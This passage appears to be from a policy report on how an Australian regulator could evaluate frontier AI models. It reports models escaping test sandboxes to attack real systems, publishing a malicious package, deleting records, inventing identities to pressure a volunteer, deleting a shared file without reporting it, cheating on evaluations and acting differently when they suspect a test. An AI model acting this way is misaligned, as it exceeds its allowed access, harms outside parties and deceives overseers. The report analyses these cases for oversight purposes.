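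Evaluators can also miss a problem if they have too little time. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs for cases in which its models had got into outside systems, and reported three incidents. The AI agents it used to speed up the search missed some runs that had internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR has at least eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, whereas UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra.

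Those four days were enough to show that the model could break into a hardened network, because UK AISI had already built the range. Evaluators can run many copies of a test at once and keep testing after a launch. Reading the records is harder to speed up. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that staff review the records manually to check that cheating has not inflated a published result, and warns that faster releases may leave too little time for this.

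Some models also recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that this weakens the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which tie release and safeguard decisions to evaluation results. People usually worry that a model will behave better when it detects a test, but it may also behave worse. Anthropic recreated one of its incidents and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right about the simulation, so they might have behaved better on a real network. But Mythos 5 had also repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems.

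Evaluators can investigate this by restarting a run partway through and changing the evidence the model sees. When Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An outside evaluator would need the records and the right version of the model to repeat these experiments, which supports Apollo Research's (2026) demand for rigorous evaluations that are hard to game.

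Monitoring agents while they are in use could catch some of what tests miss, but UK AISI reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent's misconduct are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

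A result can also go out of date when the developer changes the model. In May, a month after Claude Mythos Preview's launch, UK AISI tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version solved Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator relying on the April results would have underestimated the newer version. The remedy is to tie each result to one version and test again after a significant change, which the developer would have to report.

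### What Gray Swan's tracker adds

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes. Outside assessments are hard to compare because assessors lack common technical standards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December, runs the same tests on models from different companies.

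One of these tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was using, and did not report it. The scores range from 0.8% to 62.8%:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
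|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Chance could explain the small gap between the two OpenAI models, but not the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The scores of Google's models differ by a factor of almost eight, so a regulator can't judge a model by the company that made it. The model with the worst score belongs to Flash, Google's line of smaller, faster models, so an Australian law limited to the most advanced models might not cover it.

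Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This also makes the test harder to check, which matters because a founder of Gray Swan sits on the board of the company with the best score. An Australian regulator could ask to inspect the questions in confidence.

The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, so it does not measure how much damage the cheating does. It covers only released models and would have missed the one behind the Medicare incident. It also does not measure how dangerous a model would be if someone tried to misuse it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, and it also solved Zero Energy in every run.

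*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning of more serious problems. Some evidence for this comes from *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks where cheating could earn a reward. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. But that experiment tested the effects of training, and nobody has shown that a model scoring 8% on Gray Swan's test is ten times as likely to do something disastrous as one scoring 0.8%.

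### Tests that caused breaches

Anthropic's four incidents all took place during cyber evaluations built by one outside partner. Anthropic named it in July as Irregular, the company that also evaluated GPT-6 Astra. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
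- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first attributed these incidents mainly to operational failures. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

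Other companies have had similar accidents. InternetUA reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cyber evaluation. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

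In the tests that led to its own July incident, UK AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools. It ran one challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

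The agents misbehaved partly because some instructions wrongly indicated that the task had no solution within the rules. But they also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. Out-Law reports that the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

### What an Australian evaluator would need

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after these incidents. It now asks evaluators who test them with reduced safeguards to provide:

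- a sealed environment, normally without internet access, which they check before every evaluation;
- a supervised trial in which the model looks for ways out of that environment;
- confirmation that each task has a solution;
- instructions that state which systems and actions are allowed and which are not;
- live monitoring that ends a run if the model goes beyond them.

An Australian evaluator should adopt most of this list. However, a test based on the Medicare incident would deliberately break the rule about solvable tasks, so it would need even stronger isolation. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the evaluator would also need people on duty at night, and a team of a dozen could not cover many such runs.

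Developers are right to ask for good containment, but a reluctant company could find fault with an evaluator's security every time it wanted to postpone a test. The regulator should set the standard itself and decide disputes quickly.

Before each test, the evaluator also needs written authorisation that names the model version, the machines it may attack and the people who can stop the run. The regulator can authorise an attack on a simulated network that the evaluator owns, but it would need clear legal authority to let anyone attack a hospital or a bank. Normally the owner's permission makes such a test lawful. An accidental escape would probably not make the tester a criminal, because the federal offence of unauthorised access requires intent. A civil court might still find the tester negligent, particularly now that so many evaluators and developers have reported such accidents.

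The "failure to prevent" offence recommended by the Rapid Review could also discourage developers from giving evaluators a version of a model without safeguards. If a developer were answerable for anything its model did, it could be prosecuted for an evaluator's mistake. The legislation could make evaluators responsible for containing a model once they take control of it, but leave developers liable for dangers they knew about and concealed.

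Someone also has to pay for any damage. After an accident like the one with Mythos 5, the owners of fifteen systems and a security company might all make claims, and the evaluator and developer might blame each other. The Australian AISI is part of a government department, so it would naturally seek cover from Comcover, the government's own insurance fund. A private evaluator would need commercial insurance, which may be expensive because insurers have few past cases to base a price on. The government could cover losses above a fixed amount for accredited evaluators that had followed the containment rules. Without an arrangement like this, small Australian firms might be unable to run the riskiest tests.

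### What a bad result should trigger

A bad result does not always mean a company has done something wrong. If testers find that a model can break into hardened networks, it may be sensible to limit who can use it and warn network defenders. If a model's safeguards fail, the regulator could require a fix and a second test. An agent that ignores limits could stay off the open internet until its developer corrects the fault. A ban is appropriate when no available fix would contain a grave danger, and the case for one is strongest before the release of open weights. Penalties are better suited to misconduct by the company, such as hiding a result or launching a model during a compulsory delay.

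The regulator can publish the result alongside any of these measures. If the result describes a weakness that attackers could use, the regulator should publish the details only after the developer has fixed it.

The regulator should need less evidence for a measure that is easy to reverse. It could order a short delay if testers could not rule out a dangerous ability. Before imposing a long ban or a large fine, it should have the test repeated, show the company the records and let it appeal. Even Anthropic said it was hard to know how concerning the 30% rate was, because of uncertainty about its own test set-up.

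The law also has to define a bad result. Suppose it delayed any model that could complete 24-hour coding tasks half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol would not be delayed under METR's main estimate of 11.3 hours, but it would be if the regulator used the upper end of the range, 40 hours, or counted cheating as success. The rule would therefore have to specify which figure counts and how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities. A fixed score would also become outdated, so Parliament could describe the dangerous ability in the law and let the regulator choose and update the tests.

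The regulator could start with the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks, because a company would find it awkward to object to a limit it wrote itself. But companies could then relax their limits to avoid breaching them, so the regulator would eventually need a common minimum.

A duty merely to allow evaluation would change little without thresholds and a body with the power to act on them. R&D World reports that OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, including its written reasoning, but that METR could not produce a usable number because the model cheated. Giving that access would have fully satisfied such a duty, and OpenAI would not have had to wait for a better test or explain the cheating.

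### Whether disclosure is enough

There is a good case that publicity changes companies' behaviour without any of this. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic's search, which found breaches that had gone unnoticed for up to several months. Without an order from a regulator, Anthropic then introduced live monitoring, tightened its rules for outside testers, added tests for the same kind of failure and gave METR wide access to its records and staff. UK AISI also changed its methods after reporting its own incident, and the UK government says developers use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

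Public comparisons may add to the pressure on developers. A bank choosing an agent to work on its files can now see that one model cheated in 0.8% of runs and another in 62.8%. The developer with the worse score could lose customers long before a regulator could finish an investigation.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to disclosure. Anthropic had begun overhauling its training environments in April, before the incidents became public, so publicity can't fully explain the better conduct of its newer models. Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have changed anyone's scores. Publicity can even help sell a dangerous model, and Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the technology.

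The best evidence for disclosure comes from organisations that chose to investigate themselves and publish what they found, so it is a poor guide to what a company would do, a week before a profitable launch, with a damaging report it had hoped to keep private.
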